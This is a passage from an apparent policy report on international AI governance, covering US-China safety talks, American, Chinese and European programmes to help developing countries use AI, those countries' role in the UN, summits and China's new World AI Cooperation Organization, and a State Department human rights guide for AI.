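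*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, rather than to test models for the government. Its members include some of China's best-known AI researchers and policy experts, so it is a sensible partner for discussing methods. But it doesn't regulate companies. That is the job of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which took part in the Geneva talks.

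An American official who wants to compare testing procedures might therefore start with the association, but a warning about a Chinese model would have to reach a ministry that can order the developer to act. Treating the association as an exact copy of an American or British institute would give both sides the wrong expectations.

### Secrets, delay and shared accidents

Even careful talks can reveal sensitive information. If American officials explain which dangerous ability they test for first, they may show what worries them about their newest models. A government that is behind can also use talks to delay new restrictions while its companies catch up, by arguing that the restrictions would harm the talks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

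The United States and China each suspect that warnings about AI are a ploy to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in September, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called similar American warnings "fearmongering" meant to preserve the American lead.

So far, the talks don't appear to have delayed US restrictions on China much. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. This is only partial evidence, because outsiders can't see restrictions that officials considered and then dropped. The danger of leaks is harder to judge because neither government has said what it shared.

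The main argument for talking is that an accident can harm both countries, whichever is ahead. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. It also points to biological misuse, since capable models might give a small group abilities that only state laboratories once had. Having the better model wouldn't protect China or the United States from a pandemic that such a group started.

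This argument holds even if the governments dislike each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman says that unofficial AI talks between Brookings and Tsinghua rest on "mutual interest" rather than "mutual trust". An incident warning fits that description fairly well. The sender wants to avoid retaliation and the recipient wants to stop the damage, so both gain from an honest message. A government may still hide an embarrassing accident if it thinks nobody will trace it.

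The case is weaker for broad exchanges about the best models, where one side may learn much more than the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The two governments could start even smaller, with a weekly test message on the incident channel. This would give away no secrets and let them check whether someone answers at night.

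## Helping developing countries use AI

The United States and China discuss AI's risks, but they also compete to supply it to developing countries. These countries can accept aid, buy American technology with US government support or use what China offers, and some do all three at once.

### The size of the gap

University of Oxford researchers found that cloud companies rented out AI chips in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In 24 of these countries the chips were suitable for training a model, while those in the other nine could only run one. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count covers public clouds, so it misses any chips that a university or ministry keeps for itself.

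*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists 28 ordinary data centres in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, but the Oxford researchers found no AI chips for rent in either country. African companies and researchers have therefore had to rent computing power in Europe or the United States, which is slower and makes it harder to keep control of their data.

Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

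Middle- and low-income countries have 23% of the world's data centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). That figure includes China and India, which the World Bank counts as middle-income, so it makes most of the other countries look better off than they are. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity, and only a quarter of Nigeria's installed generating capacity is available. Chips donated to such a country could be unusable because there isn't enough power to run them.

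Prices that seem low in a rich country can be very high elsewhere. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, which was about 0.3% of economic output per person in the United States in 2024 (about $86,000) and about 11% in Kenya (about $2,200).

- Yearly cost: 20 × 12 = $240
- Share of output per person in the United States: 240 ÷ 86,000 ≈ 0.3%
- Share of output per person in Kenya: 240 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 11%

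Free chatbots reduce this problem, but many people can't get online to use them. The World Bank found that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and fewer than 5% have basic digital skills. In high-income countries the figures are 93% and 66%.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" and should adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*. The bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones.

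A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, gives this view some support. In 2024, secondary school pupils spent six weeks in after-school sessions with a teacher and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Afterwards they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils outside the programme, a large gain for six weeks. However, the other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

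### What American aid offered

In September 2024, about five weeks early, the State Department and USAID published the playbook and research agenda that Biden had ordered. The *AI in Global Development Playbook* drew on consultations with hundreds of officials, charities, companies and others around the world. It advised governments and donors on training people, building digital infrastructure, widening access to computing power, collecting local data and writing rules that protect rights.

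The *Global AI Research Agenda* was for researchers and their funders. It set out principles for AI research across borders and listed open questions, including AI's effects on jobs, as Biden had required. Both documents were free to use, but neither came with a budget, so a health ministry that wanted to follow the playbook's advice on computing power still had to find the money.

That same week, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies together promised more than $100 million for developing countries. They were to provide access to models, computing credits, training and help with local datasets.

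This pledge is hard to trace to spending. Google had announced a $120 million fund for AI education two days earlier, so it is unclear how much of the joint figure was new. The eight companies also seem not to have published a joint account of what they have since delivered. Computing credits make the total harder to interpret, because a company can value them at list price even if they cost it much less to provide. When donated credits run out, a start-up that built its product on them must pay the normal price or switch to another provider.

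Trump froze most foreign aid on taking office in January 2025. USAID's website, which had carried the playbook, went offline in February. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the agency stopped providing foreign aid and the State Department took over what remained. The playbook's advice is still usable, but USAID, which was supposed to apply it, no longer exists.

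### British, Canadian and European programmes

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, starting in Africa. Britain's share was £38 million. The partners aimed to set up or expand at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities, and to help at least ten countries write sound AI rules.

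These targets are easy to check, but they don't measure whether a laboratory does useful research or a regulator enforces its rules. The funders don't seem to have published a single account of how they spent the £80 million. Britain has since decided to cut its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, which will make it harder to renew such programmes.

Canada provides this help mainly through the International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries. In 2020 the centre and Sweden started a C$20 million programme called Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa, and Britain later became a partner. The programme pays for scholarships, policy research and work on African languages. Local researchers do much of the work, so they keep the skills if the grant ends.

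The European Union helps developing countries use AI mainly through Global Gateway, which aims to raise €300 billion of public and private investment between 2021 and 2027. The programme covers railways, energy, vaccines and undersea cables as well as digital technology. A new cable to North Africa may well do more for AI use there than a course on machine learning. But the €300 billion figure has no separate amount for AI, so it doesn't show how much the Union spends on this help.

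### How the American AI Exports Program chooses packages

Since 2025, Washington has relied on selling full-stack AI packages instead. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) requires each consortium of companies to name target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the government help it wants. The order lists education, healthcare and agriculture as possible uses but doesn't reserve anything for poor countries.

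Commerce opened applications on 1 April 2026 and closed them on 30 June. Officials first check that a proposal is complete. The Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office may then comment on it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision.

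*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the program's main conditions. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. No package may include open-weight models from China. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the model or hardware, but only for its home market. Commerce has broad discretion in choosing because it published no scoring system. It also named no priority countries.

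The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications to the US AI export program. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), but former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected. The applications show that American companies want government help, but they aren't evidence of foreign demand.

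On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and some lead more than one. Selection brings government support, not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The consortia also get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for government finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

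Finance could matter most to a poor buyer, but little may be available. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which strongly supports the programme, reports that the Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, which its chair planned to use for minerals, nuclear energy and gas. The US International Development Finance Corporation can invest up to $205 billion over six years, but it has never committed more than $12 billion in one year. The institute wants the President or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of each lender's limit for AI exports.

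The existing figures on results measure American sales, not whether the buyers' hospitals or schools improved. The institute cites research finding that each dollar from the Export-Import Bank causes $4.50 in additional exports. IFP cites a figure of $231 in exports for every dollar spent by the US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies. The $231 figure comes from the agency's own data, and some of those sales would probably have happened anyway.

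### Does the programme serve small and poor buyers?

So far there is little sign that it does. IFP warned Commerce that data-centre-sized packages would exclude many customers, because developing countries may need something smaller or may not yet know what they want. It suggested selling cloud services as well as hardware, because a company can supply cloud services from an existing data centre and expand them as demand grows.

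The U.S. Department of Commerce took a step in this direction by opening a second route on 30 November. According to the department's *AI Consortia*, a consortium can now form around a single deal and supply only the layers that deal requires. A ministry that already rents cloud computing could therefore ask for just a crop disease application, although a company would still have to think the sale was worth the paperwork.

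Strategic importance also tends to count for more than need. IFP recommends starting with regional hubs such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, none of which is a low-income country. But Commerce's November 2026 chip rule covers Brazil and Indonesia, so one part of the department could tell a buyer there that it is a priority while another tells it that it is a smuggling risk.

Rich buyers can get American chips more easily. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips. IFP notes that an earlier agreement with the United Arab Emirates took a year of intensive high-level work, and doubts that Washington could do the same for dozens of markets. Officials have complained that the Commerce and State Departments are short of staff.

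In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A simple test would be to report how many deals involve low-income countries and how many of those had first failed to find private finance.

### China's offer

China helps developing countries use AI through training, infrastructure and open-weight models. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a plan to build AI capacity in these countries and promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The Chinese government pays for these courses, but attendance doesn't show whether officials used the training when they returned home.

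The same month, President Xi Jinping promised African countries 360 billion yuan (about $51 billion) over three years in loans, aid and company investment. He gave no separate figure for AI, so, as with Global Gateway, nobody can tell how much of the total is for AI.

Chinese loans often pay for buildings and equipment from Chinese suppliers. The borrowing government owns them, but it must repay the loan and may depend on the supplier for parts and repairs. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that African policymakers have been negotiating with Huawei to convert existing data centres to use Chinese-made chips. This could give them AI computing power sooner than building new data centres, if Huawei has enough chips to supply them.

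Open-weight models are the most distinctive part of China's offer. Chinese companies pay to train them and then give them away, often under licences that let users modify the models and sell what they build with them. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a university has already downloaded. But running a model takes computing power, and the largest ones need several expensive chips, so a small clinic would have to use a smaller version or pay someone to run the full model.

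The figures on adoption are better than those on the other kinds of help, though they come from interested parties. The America First Policy Institute estimates that over 40% of African smartphone users have Chinese AI models as their default, because the phone maker Transsion built in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of these users may never open the assistant. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, but its finding is consistent with DeepSeek's low price.

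The institute also cites a count of Chinese embassy announcements, in which the share for "AI cooperation" rose from 2% in 2022 to over 10% in 2025. This shows growing diplomatic effort but not whether the projects succeeded, since Beijing would make such announcements either way.

Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. A government can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of these limits, but a person using a ready-made phone app can't.

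| | Aid | American exports | China's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donor governments, foundations and companies | The buyer, perhaps with an American loan or guarantee | Beijing for courses, usually the borrower for infrastructure, the developer for open-weight models |
| Who owns the result | Usually the local university or agency | Depends on the contract; the American company if the buyer rents cloud services | The borrower owns infrastructure; users keep downloaded models |
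| Main conditions | Grant rules and reporting | American security rules, mostly American hardware, no Chinese models in the package | Often Chinese suppliers for infrastructure; few licence conditions on models |
| What anyone has measured | Mainly laboratories, courses and policies | American export sales | Attendance, phone defaults and estimates of use |

### Kenya's experience with all three

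Kenya has accepted help with AI from many foreign donors. The African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi has managed scholarships for young AI researchers with Canadian and Swedish money. Kenya published its national AI strategy in March 2025 with support from European aid programmes. Both projects cost little and supported training and planning rather than computing hardware.

In 2019, Kenya agreed to have Huawei build a data centre and provide related services at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. A Chinese loan to Kenya was to cover the cost of about $173 million. Kenya got a national facility it could use for government data, but Konza doesn't appear to offer the kind of public AI cloud that the Oxford researchers were looking for.

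The largest American-backed project has done worse. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a geothermal-powered data centre that might eventually reach one gigawatt. Kenya's electricity demand peaked at around 2.4 gigawatts in late 2025, so a full-sized centre would have needed about two fifths as much power as the rest of the country. IFP reports that the project has stalled and cites it as a warning to match projects to real demand. The project predates the American AI Exports Program but resembles the packages the programme was designed to promote.

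The best-measured result in Kenya came from software that checks clinicians' decisions and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked on it with OpenAI. In a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits published in July 2025, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in a good result, but few data centre projects have published anything comparable.

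The assistant needed working clinics with digital records and staff who had time to read the warnings, which are the kinds of things aid has traditionally paid for. It did not need an AI data centre in Kenya. Penda depends on OpenAI, an American company, for the model, so it would have to adapt if OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew the service.

### Dependence and projects that don't last

Critics of export promotion worry about this kind of dependence on a much larger scale. GPPi expects that Washington could use access to restricted technology as leverage in trade talks, for example by requiring a country to buy American products across the whole stack. TechRepublic describes an Emirati company that reportedly agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips.

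Some supporters see dependence as an advantage. IFP recommends cloud services partly because they align companies' success "with long-term dependence on American infrastructure", and because the provider can revoke access. These features make chip smuggling and misuse less likely, but they also mean that a country could lose services its hospitals rely on because of an unrelated dispute. IFP itself warns that most countries want American technology without becoming dependent on it.

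Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre at home does not guarantee control if a foreign company runs it. A government also needs staff who can operate the system and a contract that lets it change supplier.

Supporters of exports reply that aid seldom lasts. A grant often pays for a pilot project and ends before anyone has found money for electricity, repairs and salaries. USAID's closure showed that even a large, established donor can disappear within months. A company with paying customers has a reason to keep its service running, and those customers can complain or leave.

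The reply is a strong argument against aid that ends once the equipment is bought, but a weaker one against scholarships or open datasets, which remain useful after the grant ends. Commercial projects can also fail, as the stalled data centre in Kenya shows, and companies have little reason to serve people who can't pay.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes a compromise in which development banks and donors help pay for shared computing centres that serve low- and middle-income countries. Public-interest projects would get priority, and independent reviewers would check eligibility. Open standards and contract terms would let users move their work elsewhere and keep control of their data. Sharing the centres would avoid building a half-empty one in every country, but someone would still have to pay the running costs each year, and the members would have to agree on where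 to put the machines.

An ordinary aid grant or export loan can include the same safeguards. The agreement should state who pays for electricity and staff in the fifth year, what the recipient keeps if the supplier leaves, and how the recipient can move its data. It should also require the donor or lender to publish what it actually spent and one result for users, such as treatment errors in clinics.

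## Giving developing countries a say in the rules

A country can receive training, computing credits and a data centre without gaining influence over the rules for AI. A country has a say when its government helps decide which risks a treaty covers, what a technical standard requires or how an international body spends its money.

A large country can try to regulate AI companies itself. Smaller countries may lack the staff and economic weight to do so, and then have to live with decisions made elsewhere, according to *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Many of these countries also supply the AI industry with rare-earth metals and workers who screen harmful content. If they are absent from talks on AI rules, other governments have little reason to raise mining pollution or those workers' conditions.

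### Counting the seats

UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's 193 members, took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Most of these countries are in the Global South. The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The count comes from a 2024 report by a UN advisory body.

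The result depends heavily on which initiatives the advisory body chose. The G7 and G20 have fixed memberships, so most countries couldn't have joined their statements. The list also omits the recommendation on AI ethics that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted in 2021. Including it would reduce the 118 almost to zero, but wouldn't give those countries much more influence.

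*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) looks at treaties, standards bodies and summits separately. It uses "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. The term includes China.

According to one paper, 16 countries had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority. The signatories did include two middle-income developing countries, Georgia and Moldova, which signed in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay also helped negotiate the text, which gave them some say in the treaty without taking on its duties. A list of signatories can therefore understate a country's influence as well as overstate it.

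Okolo and Raji's discussion of standards covers the OECD and UNESCO, which issue broad principles rather than technical specifications. Of the OECD's members, they count only Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico in the Global Majority. Other Global Majority countries, including Brazil and Egypt, follow the OECD's AI principles without being members. Developing countries can vote on ISO's technical standards, but a vote on a finished draft usually matters less than having an engineer on the drafting committee for several years, and a small ministry may be unable to afford that.

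Rich countries hosted the first three global AI summits, so African governments organised their own. Rwanda held a summit in April 2025 with the World Economic Forum, and 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed the resulting Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund, which would be more useful than another set of principles if it received contributions.

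African governments write somewhat different rules when they draft their own. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers electronic waste, data centres' demand for water and the loss of indigenous knowledge, while the EU AI Act mainly sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. This difference is probably the best evidence for Okolo and Raji's argument that developing countries should help write international texts from the start instead of signing finished ones. However, the African strategy isn't binding, and it has no force over the foreign companies whose models most Africans use.

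### The routes that national policies support

Governments that promise to include developing countries can mean quite different things.

| Route | How developing countries take part | What it can produce | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One vote for each country | Resolutions that don't bind members | China and most developing countries; the United States in 2024 |
| UN scientific panel | As individual experts | Reports on the evidence | Most UN members, against American objections |
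| UN global dialogue | Every government may attend | A summary of the discussion | Most UN members |
| AI summits | By invitation, or as host | Voluntary declarations | Britain, South Korea, France, India |
| Council of Europe convention | As negotiators, then as parties if invited | Binding duties on the parties | European governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | As members | Joint projects, perhaps guidelines | China |

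European Union rules also influence developing countries, which have no formal part in writing them. Okolo and Raji describe this "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments abroad copy European rules. Brazil's draft AI law, for example, sorts systems by risk much as the EU's does. Copying saves a small government the work of drafting, but critics doubt that the rules fit countries with different institutions and fewer people to enforce them.

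### Equal votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls on members to protect human rights and to help poorer countries get access to the technology. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation in capacity building, with more than 140 co-sponsors. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can cite against American chip controls.

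An equal vote gave developing countries limited influence over the two resolutions. Every developing country could have objected to either text, but the United States and China chose the subjects and wrote the first drafts. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and neither provides money or requires companies to do anything.

In September 2024, the UN's members also agreed on the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, again without a vote.

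The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not on behalf of their governments. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list for the General Assembly to approve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This limits the share of American and Chinese experts, who would otherwise probably dominate. A Kenyan scientist on the panel can make sure its reports cover evidence from Kenya, but can't negotiate for the Kenyan government.

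LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about three fifths of the membership voted in favor. The United States objected strongly, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

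The first global dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Under the 2025 rules, two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion, and governments don't negotiate a binding text. The dialogue therefore lets small countries speak to the governments that matter most for AI, but doesn't give them a way to make those governments act.

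Supporters of the UN route argue that global rules need the consent of the countries they affect, and that the UN is the only forum where nearly all of them already have a seat. Opponents answer that the UN's 193 member governments work slowly and agree on vague texts, and that governments with poor human rights records get the same vote as everyone else. Both arguments have some merit. The UN is better suited to collecting evidence and agreeing on broad aims than to testing models or responding to an emergency.

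### New Delhi, February 2026

A developing country can also gain influence by hosting a summit. In February 2026, India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country, in New Delhi. The Indian government shifted the agenda from the dangers of frontier models towards access to computing power, skills and practical uses.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The declaration covers seven subjects, including wider access to AI resources, trustworthy systems, science and training. It also takes note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely.

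More countries signed this agreement than the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they took on no firmer duties. The American delegation could sign easily because nothing in the text limited American companies. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the administration rejected global governance of AI altogether.

Hosting the summit let India decide which subjects the delegates discussed and which projects the declaration promoted. But that influence is temporary, since Switzerland is due to host the next summit and could return to the earlier agenda.

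### China's 2025 plan and its new organization

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include digital infrastructure, open-source development, data, energy use, safety testing and help for developing countries. The Chinese government endorsed the UN's planned panel and dialogue, and wanted ISO and the International Telecommunication Union to play a large part in setting standards. Neither country's plan sets deadlines, but only China's treats a bigger role for developing countries as an aim in itself.

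At the same conference, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Egypt, Qatar and Brazil also signed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which gave the event some legitimacy but did not make the organization a UN body.

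Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

### What the organization can do

The draft agreement that Kazakhstan's government published for comment limits members' joint work to civilian purposes and lists AI governance, standardisation and safe development, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

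Three days after the signing, the Chinese financial news site Yicai published an official account of the organization's priorities. The organization will put capacity building first, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will then match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. It will also support the UN's role in governing AI.

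These priorities do not include drafting guidelines, which Ma described in 2025 as the first task. The organization may still write some, since the Kazakh draft mentions standardization. But according to the same official account, the organization is a platform for exchange and cooperation that won't place unnecessary constraints on any member's AI development, and members remain free to work with other countries. These assurances make joining easier but also make it less likely that the organization will change how anyone regulates AI.

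Little is public about who will control the organization. The agreement covers structure, membership and decision-making, and China says members will respect sovereign equality and proceed by consultation. The official summaries leave out the voting rule, the budget and the number of ratifications needed before the agreement takes effect. A small country should study those clauses before it ratifies. If members decide by consensus, any of them, including China, can block a proposal. If they decide by simple majority, 20 of the 38 could outvote China, the host. Equal votes would count for less if China paid most of the costs and employed most of the staff.

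China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) describes China as the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti. As of early December, there seems to be no public announcement that the agreement is in force. Yicai reported that in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still describing work to get the organization running.

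### Why countries joined or stayed out

Xi Jinping presented the organization as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) in Botswana's Daily News. TNW repeats less enthusiastic remarks that an Asian diplomat made to Reuters. The diplomat said China had been gaining ground in Southeast Asia through capacity building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Letting China speak for them doesn't give developing countries their own say, although membership might.

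Kazakhstan has explained its reasons for joining the organization more fully than most. Its AI ministry expects members to develop common approaches to the safe and ethical use of AI (kt.kz, *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's researchers and patents in Shanghai (Akorda, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). He also offered to host the organization's first session in Astana (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026). The host can usually influence the agenda of a first session, so the offer was a practical bid for a say in the rules as well as for prestige.

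Kazakhstan also joined the American side. It signed up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026, three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). The same day it joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, an American-backed statement that favours "pro-innovation regulation" and support for start-ups. Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed for Kazakhstan in both Washington and Shanghai. This is a sensible way for a middle-sized country to keep its options open, as neither side has yet made it choose.

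For Russia, the organization is also a way to work more closely with Beijing. Vesti cites the Russian foreign ministry's view that AI will become another area of cooperation between the two countries. Russia already has a seat in other international bodies, including the G20 and the UN Security Council, where it has a veto.

The United States has not joined. The administration objects to global regulation of AI in general, and an organization that China proposed and hosts is an obvious example of the Chinese influence that the Action Plan was meant to counter. American officials may also see little to gain from a body that mainly offers training and technology, because the United States has plenty of both.

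No member of the European Union was among the first 37 signatories. European governments have explained their reasons much less than the American government has, so those reasons are partly guesswork. They supported the UN panel, so they can't object to international governance in general. They already have the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, and probably see little reason to help build a rival forum whose public aims emphasize human rights much less. Staying out means they will have no vote if the organization starts writing standards that African and Asian buyers adopt.

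### Has membership changed any rule?

So far, no AI rule appears to have changed because a country joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization has published no guidelines, and signing the agreement didn't require members to amend their laws.

Brazil and Indonesia both signed in Shanghai in July 2026, but their seats in the organization gave them no influence over the American chip rule of November. That rule covers both countries and may affect their access to AI more than anything the organization does in its first year. The New Delhi declaration gave them no influence over the rule either, even though the United States had endorsed the declaration's aim of wider access to AI resources.

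A few months is a short time in which to judge an international organization, so it would be better to look again after its first sessions. A small member getting a Chinese proposal changed, or any government turning a shared guideline into law, would be better evidence of influence than a rise from 38 members to 50.

National policies could allow the same test in other forums. A government that hosts a summit or leads a UN resolution can send its draft to developing countries several months ahead, while the text is still easy to change. It can pay for a technical adviser as well as travel, because a delegate who can't assess a clause on model testing is unlikely to improve it. After the meeting, it can publish the amendments developing countries proposed and mark which ones the final text includes.

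## Protecting human rights abroad

A government's seat at the UN or in the Shanghai organization does little for people whom that government spies on or wrongly jails. Some national AI safety policies therefore promise to protect individuals in other countries, but most of these promises are voluntary, and the binding rules tend not to apply abroad.

### The State Department's guide

In Section 11(c) of the 2023 order, Biden called for "rights-affirming" AI abroad, but the order doesn't define the phrase. The State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a July 2024 guide that the order had not required, gives the fullest explanation.

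The department wrote the guide for governments, companies and charities. It had noticed that people who build AI often know little about human rights, so it based the guide on a method that many of them already use, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides risk management into four "functions".

| Function | Purpose | What the State Department asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | Publish a human rights policy for AI, train staff, check suppliers, and plan how to retire a harmful system |
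| Map | Understand the setting and decide whether to go ahead | Define a limited purpose, consult people the system could affect, and compare it with less risky alternatives |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Choose indicators of harm, including harm to particular groups, and involve assessors who didn't build the system |
| Manage | Act on the risks | Deal first with the most severe and likely harms, publish incidents, and give victims somewhere to seek redress |

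The department also explains what can go wrong at each stage of a system's life. A designer may build a tool for tracking vehicles without considering that a buyer could use it to harass people. A data team may collect too few photos of people from one ethnic group, and the police may arrest the wrong person as a result. Testers may miss biased answers, or managers may let staff act on the system's output without checking it. Once the system is running, a victim may have nobody to report a mistake to, so it happens again.

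The most demanding request, under "Map", is that an organisation should show that AI suits the task better than options that pose less risk to human rights, including ones that don't use AI. A company that took this seriously would sometimes turn down a profitable contract. But the guide isn't binding, and the department assigned nobody to check who followed it.

In a footnote, the department referred sellers of surveillance technology to separate guidance from 2020, during Trump's first term. That guidance, also voluntary, asked them to examine a foreign government's human rights record before a sale, and to consider refusing if they couldn't reduce a serious risk.

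### Firmer rules for American agencies

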